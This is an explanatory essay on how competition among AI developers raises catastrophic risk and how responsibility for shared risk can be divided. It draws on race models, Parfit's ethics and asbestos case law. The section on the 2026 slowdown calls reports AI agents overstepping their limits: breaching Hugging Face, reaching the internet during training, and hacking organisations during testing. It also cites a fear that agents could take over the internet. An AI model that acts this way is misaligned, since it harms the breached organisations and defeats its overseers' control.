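Suppose five independent developers each have a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe, and one lets its risk rise to 20%. Total risk rises from 41.0% to 47.5%. If the other four then let their own risks rise to 19%, each can truthfully say it is safer than the first, but total risk reaches 65.6%.

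Standards can also erode through the "boiling frog" effect, as small relaxations add up. If all five developers raise their own risk by half a percentage point four times, each of the 20 steps adds only about 0.3 points to total risk, but together they add 6.3. Williams and colleagues think either path is plausible unless a regulator intervenes. They also list commercial reasons to keep high standards. A reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, prepare a company for future regulation and protect it after an accident.

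Competition may also make a given risk look smaller to the people taking it. A company's leaders might reason that if AI kills everyone, they will die whichever company built it, whereas being first brings them profit and power. Each company's risk also makes the next company's look smaller. An independent risk of one percentage point adds a full point to total risk if nobody else poses any, but only 0.66 points if rivals already pose a 34.4% risk, and 0.2 points if they pose 80%.

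Sceptics reply that the people building AI bear much of the danger themselves, and that most executives want ordinary profits rather than power over their rivals. They also argue that if companies wanted everyone to slow down, they should be lobbying for it, and the sceptics saw no sign of that. In July 2026, however, senior employees of several leading companies signed a statement asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down.

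### Two models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to model how much risk competing AI teams would choose to take. It assumes that the first AI will be powerful enough to transform the world, so each team is tempted to skimp on safety to finish first. The paper finds that extra teams and greater enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

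An example shows why enmity matters. Suppose two teams each choose the probability that their AI will be safe, and each point of safety a team adds reduces its progress by one point. The leading team starts 20 points ahead. The second team values a safe victory by the leader half as much as its own.

If the leader chooses 40% safety, the second team can overtake it only by going below 20%. Its chance of a safe victory would then be just under 20%, while letting the leader win is worth 20% to it (half of 40%), so it holds back. If the leader chose more than 40%, overtaking would be worthwhile. If the second team saw no value in the leader's success, the leader could choose at most 20% safety without being overtaken.

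Armstrong and colleagues also find that the danger increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities. This is awkward for OpenAI, which plans to publish its progress on perplexity despite the competitive sensitivity, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. The aim is to support common safety thresholds, but rivals would also learn from the figures how far ahead or behind they are.

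In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) assumes instead that several developers will have competing products. Each chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its version of the same technology. Looser restrictions make the product stronger, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. Whether that happens depends only on the developer with the loosest restrictions.

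A developer that is more careful than its most reckless rival can therefore loosen its restrictions and improve its chance of winning without adding any risk. All the developers end up as reckless as the one that most wants to win. This happens when everyone acts on the overdetermination argument. Each developer is right that its own caution would achieve nothing, but they could all be safer if they held back together.

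Let N be the number of developers and π the value of winning to the keenest of them, as a fraction of how bad a catastrophe would be. Let α measure how much a stronger product improves the chance of winning. If risk rises in proportion to looseness, Polborn's formula for the safest stable outcome is:

chance of catastrophe = 1 / [1 + N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)απ)]

Suppose winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe, so π is 0.1. If α is 3, a developer that is 10% looser than its only rival wins 57% of the time. If α is 30, it wins 95% of the time.

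| Number of developers | Chance of catastrophe if α is 3 | Chance of catastrophe if α is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 38.0% |

For five developers, the formula gives 4.5% and 32.0%. But it tests only whether a developer would gain from loosening its restrictions slightly, and with five developers, one can gain from loosening them a lot even when a slight change would not help. In the outcomes shown in the table, no developer would gain from either. These are the best of the stable outcomes, which always include complete recklessness by everyone.

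Polborn concludes that two competitors are the worst case, because with more of them a little extra recklessness is less likely to decide who wins. On this model, a fifth developer would make the other four slightly more careful, whereas the 9.1 points came from developers reacting by becoming less careful.

This reassuring result depends on the risks being perfectly correlated, because one unknown threshold applies to every developer. If two developers each posed an independent 6.7% risk, the total risk would be 12.9%, and five at 4.7% each would produce 21.4%. Developers might choose different levels of risk if they knew their risks were independent, but lower individual risks don't necessarily mean a lower total. In both models, though, a developer with no rivals would be safer.

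### The unilateralist's curse

Restraint can also fail without rivalry if one developer misjudges the danger, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose an AI system would do more harm than good, and each of five well-meaning developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it should be released. The chance that at least one releases it is 41.0%, rising to 65.1% with ten developers.

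The curse is weaker if developers tend to make the same mistakes, as they might if they relied on the same safety tests. If the two-state model's probabilities for failures are applied to these mistakes, the chance of a wrong release falls to 14.4%. But correlation makes agreement less reassuring. A majority of the five would wrongly approve the system 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% if their judgements were independent.

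A developer can partly correct for the unilateralist's curse by taking its rivals' doubts seriously. Suppose a system is as likely to be safe as harmful, and each developer judges it correctly 90% of the time. If one developer thinks it is safe and four others independently disagree, the chance that it is safe is about 0.14%. If the other four relied on the same test, their opinions would count as one, and the chance would be 50%.

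The curse applies only when going ahead would be harmful. When a system would be beneficial, it helps that only one developer has to be willing to go ahead. If any of the five could veto such a system, and each had an independent 10% chance of objecting wrongly, they would block it 41.0% of the time.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

The events of 2026 provide some evidence about whether real companies would carry on regardless. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face. He feared that a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months.

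The essay proposed three steps:

- Leading AI companies would give outside evaluators continuous access similar to that of an employee.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outsiders confirm it, but he was not asking anyone to stop training models.

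The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* says that leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI all agreed within 24 hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to adopt outside evaluators too. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. According to a complaint described in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed that day.

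Two days later, Altman wrote that "pacing" meant accepting slower progress than OpenAI could otherwise achieve, not stopping. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* also quotes Altman as saying that companies need not wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption before acting.

On 30 November, Amodei went further and outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of frontier development. The last would block models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

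Promises to slow down are easy to make, so actual pauses are better evidence. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* describe OpenAI's two training pauses. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* covers Anthropic's delay and the model OpenAI held back.

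| Month | Company | What it did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and put its largest planned run on hold | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities |
| September | OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models, then resumed in October without internet access | An AI agent in training had reached the internet |
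| September | OpenAI | Halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour |
| November | Anthropic | Delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January | A higher standard of safety, with no specific incident |

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes the wait as an experiment.

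### Whether one company moved the others

The timing suggests the companies were mostly reacting to the same events. OpenAI's first pause began more than three weeks before Amodei's September essay. The day before the essay appeared, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that, at a staff meeting, Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. In his reply to Amodei, Altman also said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks.

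Several companies had recent incidents of their own. According to KTVU, Anthropic discovered in July that Claude had hacked three organisations during testing, a Meta model committed a similar breach in August, and Google admitted in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Amodei urged every company to act as if the Hugging Face breach had been its own.

The measures that companies adopted show more evidence of influence. OpenAI accepted outside evaluators on the day Amodei proposed them. Altman hoped other companies would copy OpenAI's practice of writing a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe, before major training runs. Anthropic's delay is the most likely example of a pause that a rival encouraged, since no incident prompted it and OpenAI had already paused twice. But Amodei presented it as a first step towards Anthropic's own proposals, so a rival's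 influence is only a possibility.

If a shared alarm caused the pauses, a company cannot take much credit for its rivals' restraint, but it also cannot assume that they would ignore a warning that it ignored. Suppose an incident reveals that the technology in the two-state model is unsafe, and one developer carries on anyway. The table shows how much risk that developer adds, depending on how likely each of the other four is to stop, assuming they decide independently.

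| Chance that each rival stops | Points of risk added by the developer that carries on |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 |
| 50% | 8.0 |
| 80% | 40.7 |
| 100% | 91 |

The developer's system is equally dangerous in every row, but the excuse that others would have caused the catastrophe anyway is true only if they do carry on.

### Evidence that others would carry on

The calls for restraint have not obviously slowed the industry. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown. METR reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought much of the increase came from AI's help with research. If that pace lasted a year, Anthropic could lose six weeks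 of work and still make about 77% more progress than in a full year at the old pace.

Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. AI shares fell after the September announcements, which gives companies another reason to keep going. But Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, which suggests that investors do not always punish restraint, although a single day's trading is little evidence of the long-term financial effect.

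Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting Amodei set the pace, because his company, Anthropic, is winning the race. A slowdown could benefit the leader, and rivals might see an agreement as a way to keep them behind. Karpf also rejects the idea that the race is inevitable, because regulation can change what companies find profitable.

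Antitrust law may make it harder for developers to agree to slow down. On 18 September, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, arguing that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so made their paid subscriptions less valuable. Huamani notes that the plaintiffs do not object if each company decides on its own to slow down. US antitrust law generally forbids agreements between competitors but not similar decisions they reach separately, so the case may also depend on whether the companies coordinated or just reacted to the same events. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss some safety matters.

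The US government has so far relied partly on voluntary promises. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic and other leading companies signed an agreement with President Trump to police their own models. Amodei's November proposals go beyond that agreement. For instance, they would make outside testing mandatory.

The companies that answered Amodei in September are only part of the industry. In 2025, Williams and colleagues counted 13 organisations with safety frameworks, which also include Nvidia, Cohere and Shanghai AI Lab. If one system's failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, restraint by the leading developers only delays the danger unless the others also slow down or the leaders use the time to find a solution that everyone adopts.

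China is the hardest case for a slowdown among American companies. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for safety research, but the estimated US lead over China is only six to twelve months. Anthropic's six-week delay alone equals between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. If Chinese developers continued at full speed, a one-year slowdown would use up all of it.

Amodei proposes slowing Chinese developers as well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists export restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. Chinese companies that learn from American models might also slow down when those models improve more slowly. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help both countries react to the same warnings, but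 it does not commit developers in either country to slowing down.

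## Responsibility when no single developer makes the difference

In the two-state model, each of the five developers makes a marginal contribution of 0.87 percentage points. These contributions add up to 4.3 points, but total risk is 14.4 points, so about 10 points are not attributed to any developer. If the risks are independent, the gap is about 8 points out of a total of 41.

The developers' marginal contributions leave out the risk from futures where at least two systems fail, which becomes a practical problem when somebody has to pay for the risk. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and the five developers set up a mutual insurance fund like the one Trout and colleagues suggest. The expected cost is $14.4 billion. If each developer paid for only its marginal contribution, the fund would collect $4.3 billion and fall $10.1 billion short.

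### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result among its contributors so that the shares add up to the whole. If developers are added to a group one at a time, a developer's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to total risk over all possible orders.

If two developers pose independent risks of 20% (A) and 10% (B), the total risk is 28%. A adds 20 percentage points if it is counted first and 18 if it is counted second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 19 points. B adds 10 or 8, so its value is 9. The two values add up to the total of 28.

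Five developers can arrive in 120 different orders, but if they are all alike, only a developer's place in the order matters.

| Place in the order of arrival | Points added, independent risks | Points added, two-state model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Second | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| Third | 8.1 | 0.96 |
| Fourth | 7.3 | 0.88 |
| Fifth | 6.6 | 0.87 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **8.2** | **2.9** |

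Marginal contribution treats every developer as the last to arrive, so the contributions add up to less than the total risk. The Shapley value instead averages each developer's marginal contribution over all possible orders of arrival.

Dividing responsibility for each catastrophe equally among the developers whose systems failed gives the same result. If only one system fails, its developer is responsible for the whole catastrophe, and if all five fail, each developer is responsible for a fifth. A developer with a more dangerous system gets a larger share because its system fails more often.

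### Why a share is a poor guide to choice

A developer needs to know its marginal contribution to work out what would change if it stopped. In the two-state model, stopping reduces total risk by 0.87 points, less than the developer's 2.9-point share, because the other four developers' shares each rise from 2.9 to 3.4 points.

People can choose badly if they judge an action by their share of the benefit it helps produce. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) shows this in *Reasons and Persons* with the example of a hundred trapped miners, whom any four people can rescue by standing on a platform. Four people are on their way. A fifth could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If the fifth joins, each rescuer's share is 20 lives, which looks better than ten. But the other four would have saved all the miners anyway, so if the fifth joins, ten people die who could have been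 saved.

A share can also understate the difference one person makes. Suppose only four people are available and all four must take part. Each one's share is 25 lives, so leaving to save 50 other people looks better, but the hundred miners would then die. The Shapley value gives the same shares of 20 and 25, so rescuers who relied on it would make the same mistakes.

A developer could make the first mistake by shutting down to remove its 2.9-point share when it could have stayed open and done research that lowered total risk by two points. Shares work better for dividing costs, as in the insurance fund, where somebody has to cover the whole amount.

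### Acts that cause harm together

Although Parfit prefers to measure an act's effects by the difference it makes, he does not excuse everyone whose act makes no difference. In his main example, X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed the victim. Neither shot makes the victim worse off, given the other. If only the effects of single acts mattered, neither X nor Y would have done anything wrong, which Parfit calls absurd. He concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

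Holding a group responsible for a harm requires a rule for who belongs to the group, or anyone could be included. Parfit picks the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If the AI systems of three out of five developers fail, and any one failure would have been enough to cause a catastrophe, the group is those three developers.

Two further cases are relevant to companies that say they build AI only because their rivals do. In the first, X poisons someone, and Y kills the victim painlessly before the poison works. Both belong to the group responsible for the death, because the victim would have lived only if both had acted differently. In the second, Y kills the poisoned victim only because the victim is already certain to die and the killing will save someone else's life. X alone is responsible, because Y would not have killed the victim if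 X had not poisoned them.

To claim Y's position in the second case, a company would have to be willing to stop if its rivals did, and do some real good by continuing. The excuse also gets weaker as more companies use it. If each of five companies would stop once the other four had, any four of them could have prevented the catastrophe, so there is no single smallest group to blame. Parfit acknowledges that the rule needs additions for cases like this.

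Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* describes a thousand torturers who each press a button that slightly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. Nobody can notice the effect of any one button, but together the buttons cause severe pain. Parfit thinks each torturer acts as wrongly as one who inflicts all that pain on a single victim. On this view, a company that divides a dangerous upgrade into many small ones could not excuse itself on the grounds that each one is small.

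### Judging a choice by the difference it makes

Four years later, in a rough draft titled *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew the argument about sets of acts. He defends the consequentialist view that people should do whatever has the best expected results, given what they have reason to believe. On this view, people don't need a separate rule about what they do together.

The draft's explanation of the two shooters depends on what each of them knew. If neither knew about the other, each had good reason to expect that shooting would kill someone, so each acted wrongly. If they agreed beforehand, each made the other's shot more likely, which was also wrong. Each could expect to make no difference only if they had no agreement and each was certain that the other would shoot anyway. Even then, Parfit thinks their motives might deserve blame.

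AI developers do not have that certainty, because none of them knows whether the others' systems will fail. The figure of 0.87 percentage points already accounts for this uncertainty. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, that figure amounts to about 69 million expected deaths. Even if the technology were known to be unsafe and four rivals were certain to carry on, a fifth developer would still add 0.006 percentage points, or about 480,000 expected deaths.

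Parfit argues in his earlier book that it is a mistake to ignore small chances when the stakes are high. A nuclear engineer might reasonably disregard a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but not the same chance of killing a million people. So a consequentialist cannot excuse a developer just because its marginal contribution to the risk is small. The developer would have to show that the benefits of its work outweigh the expected harm.

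It might be able to do so even when the industry as a whole does more harm than good. Suppose each developer's system brings $2 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. In the two-state model, the net result depends on how many of the five continue, as follows.

| Developers that carry on | Benefits | Expected cost of catastrophe | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $10 billion | $14.4 billion | −$4.4 billion |
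| 4 | $8 billion | $13.5 billion | −$5.5 billion |
| 3 | $6 billion | $12.7 billion | −$6.7 billion |
| 2 | $4 billion | $11.7 billion | −$7.7 billion |
| 1 | $2 billion | $10.0 billion | −$8.0 billion |
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Each departure except the last makes things worse. Any one of the five developers can therefore truthfully say that leaving would make the world worse off, even though the world would be better off if all five left.

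The 1988 draft compares such a position to a low peak on a map, where every step away leads downhill but the whole group could move to a higher peak. Parfit accepts that each person may then act rightly while the group acts wrongly, just as people who are each weak may be strong together. But only individuals can deserve blame, so if each is blameless, no one can be blamed for what the group does.

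A critic could object that this brings back the conclusion Parfit had earlier called absurd, that five companies can cause a catastrophe without any of them being at fault. Parfit's 1984 book gives a more practical answer, which is that people should ask whether they belong to a group that could do better, and should persuade the others if they can. A consequentialist can agree, because persuading others also has consequences. In the example, a developer with a one-in-ten chance of getting all five to stop would produce an expected benefit of $440 million by trying.

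A developer that has some influence over its rivals should therefore do much the same thing under either view. The two views differ on what a developer should do if it has tried and failed to reach an agreement and is sure that the others will carry on.

Some philosophers also doubt that belonging to a group can make an act wrong if the act played no part in causing the harm. Lawyers have had to work out what counts as playing a part.

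### Tests of causation in law

Courts usually decide whether someone caused a harm by asking whether it would have happened but for that person's conduct. In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021), the UK Supreme Court agreed that this "but-for" test gives the right answer in the vast majority of cases. It fails when there are more causes than necessary. The court imagined 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No single person was needed, so the test implies that nobody's actions destroyed the bus.

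The legal scholar Richard Wright's test, set out in *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (2001), avoids this result. It counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of existing conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Suppose any 14 of the 20 people could have pushed the bus over. Each person, together with 13 others, forms a sufficient set that would be too small without that person, so all 20 are causes.

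A New York court reached a similar result in 1904, in a case about 26 mills that released sewage into a creek. Each mill released too little to do any damage by itself, but the combined smell made a landowner's property useless. The court held that all the mills had caused the damage.

Wright's test also distinguishes overdetermination from replacement. If two fires merge and burn down a house, both are causes, even if either alone would have been enough. If the first fire destroys the house before the second arrives, only the first is a cause. By the same reasoning, a developer whose system causes a catastrophe cannot deny having caused it by arguing that a rival would have done so three months later.

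The test identifies who contributed but not how much each should pay. Someone who throws a lit match into a raging forest fire contributes to it, but Wright would not make that person pay for the forest. The Supreme Court held that whether something counts as a cause depends on why someone is asking, and is not purely a question of fact. In a case about insurance against local outbreaks of disease, it decided that local Covid-19 cases could count as a cause of national restrictions that would have been imposed without them. That decision depended on what the insurance contracts meant, so it does not show how a court would treat a careless AI company.

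Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept the NESS test and that courts increasingly accept it once they know about it. But it is not yet standard everywhere. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, for example, recommends that Scottish courts replace their current approach with it.

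### The asbestos cases

Williams and colleagues apply the problem to AI companies with an example about asbestos. A worker spends time at five mines, none of which provides protection, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause mesothelioma, a deadly cancer. Each mine's owner can correctly say that the worker would have become ill anyway, since four of the five mines would have had to protect the worker to prevent the disease. But each mine forms a sufficient set with any one of the others, so Wright's test counts all five as causes. Courts in some countries would hold every owner liable.

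The leading English cases involve a slightly different difficulty, that of proving who caused the harm. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma after more than one employer had negligently exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell which employer's asbestos had caused the cancer, so no worker could prove a case against any employer. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, unanimously found for the workers. According to the Law Gazette's *Personal injury law*, Lord Bingham said that a decision for the employers would "reflect no credit on the law".

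In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, which is similar to dividing liability by Shapley value. Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma later that year, so a victim can recover the full amount from any responsible employer, which can then seek contributions from the others.

Even an employer that added little to the risk can be liable for full damages. *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011) concerned Enid Costello, whose work raised her asbestos exposure only 18% above what she would have had from the general environment. If risk rises in proportion to exposure, the chance that her employer's asbestos caused her mesothelioma was about 15%. The company argued that it should be liable only if it had more than doubled her risk, but the Supreme Court held it liable.

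Lawyers disagree about how closely these cases match the five-mines example. *Causation in personal injury after (and before) Sienkiewicz* (2012) treats *Fairchild* as a case of overdetermination. But as the Supreme Court explained, judges created the special rule because nobody understood exactly how asbestos causes mesothelioma. In the mines example, everyone knows that any two exposures are enough.

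If terrorists used three companies' AI models to plan an attack and investigators could not tell which had given the decisive help, the case would resemble *Fairchild*. If each model had given enough help on its own, it would be a case of overdetermination. A court might hold all three companies liable in either situation, but it would have to extend rules that judges developed for very different harms.

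A company that lowers its safeguards because a rival's are weaker may also worsen its legal position. Williams and colleagues point out that the company would have trouble calling a risk unforeseeable after having taken precautions against it. OpenAI promises to give public notice before using its competitor clause, and that notice could become evidence against it.

### Risks that have not yet caused harm

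All these rules help only people who have already suffered harm. The Supreme Court describes the *Fairchild* rule as applying when a victim contracts mesothelioma, so a worker who was exposed to asbestos but stayed healthy could not use it. In the two-state model, there is an 85.6% chance that no catastrophe happens, in which case the five developers would owe nothing under such rules for the risk they had imposed on everyone else.

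The prospect of paying compensation can still make companies more careful, but this incentive is weakest for the largest catastrophes. A company cannot pay more than it has, and nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

Governments can instead forbid dangerous conduct before it causes harm. In *Arch*, the Supreme Court mentions a driver who commits an offence by going at 31 miles per hour where the limit is 30, even though 29 is hardly any safer. The driver cannot escape a fine by showing that other cars were speeding too. A legal limit on the risk from each AI system could work the same way, without requiring a regulator to calculate how much the system adds to the risk from its rivals.

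### How correlation separates the measures

The table compares three measures for one of the five developers. The last column shows the chance that its system fails. If failures happen at the same time, so that none comes too late to matter, that chance is also the chance that the developer would count as a cause of a catastrophe under Wright's test.

| How the five failures depend on each other | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Chance that its own system fails |
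|---|---|---|---|
| No two ever fail together | 10 points | 10 points | 10% |
| Independent | 6.6 points | 8.2 points | 10% |
| Two-state model | 0.87 points | 2.9 points | 10% |
| All fail or none does | 0 points | 2.0 points | 10% |

When the risks are independent, the Shapley value is a quarter higher than the marginal contribution, so the choice between them makes little practical difference. In the two-state model, the Shapley value is more than three times as high. If the systems either all fail or all work, each developer's marginal contribution is zero, so none of the risk is assigned to anyone.

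The measures would differ most if developers discovered that the technology was unsafe and all five carried on. A catastrophe would then be almost certain. Each developer's own system would have a 91% chance of failing, and its Shapley value would be 20 percentage points, but it could truthfully say that it added only 0.006 percentage points to the total risk.
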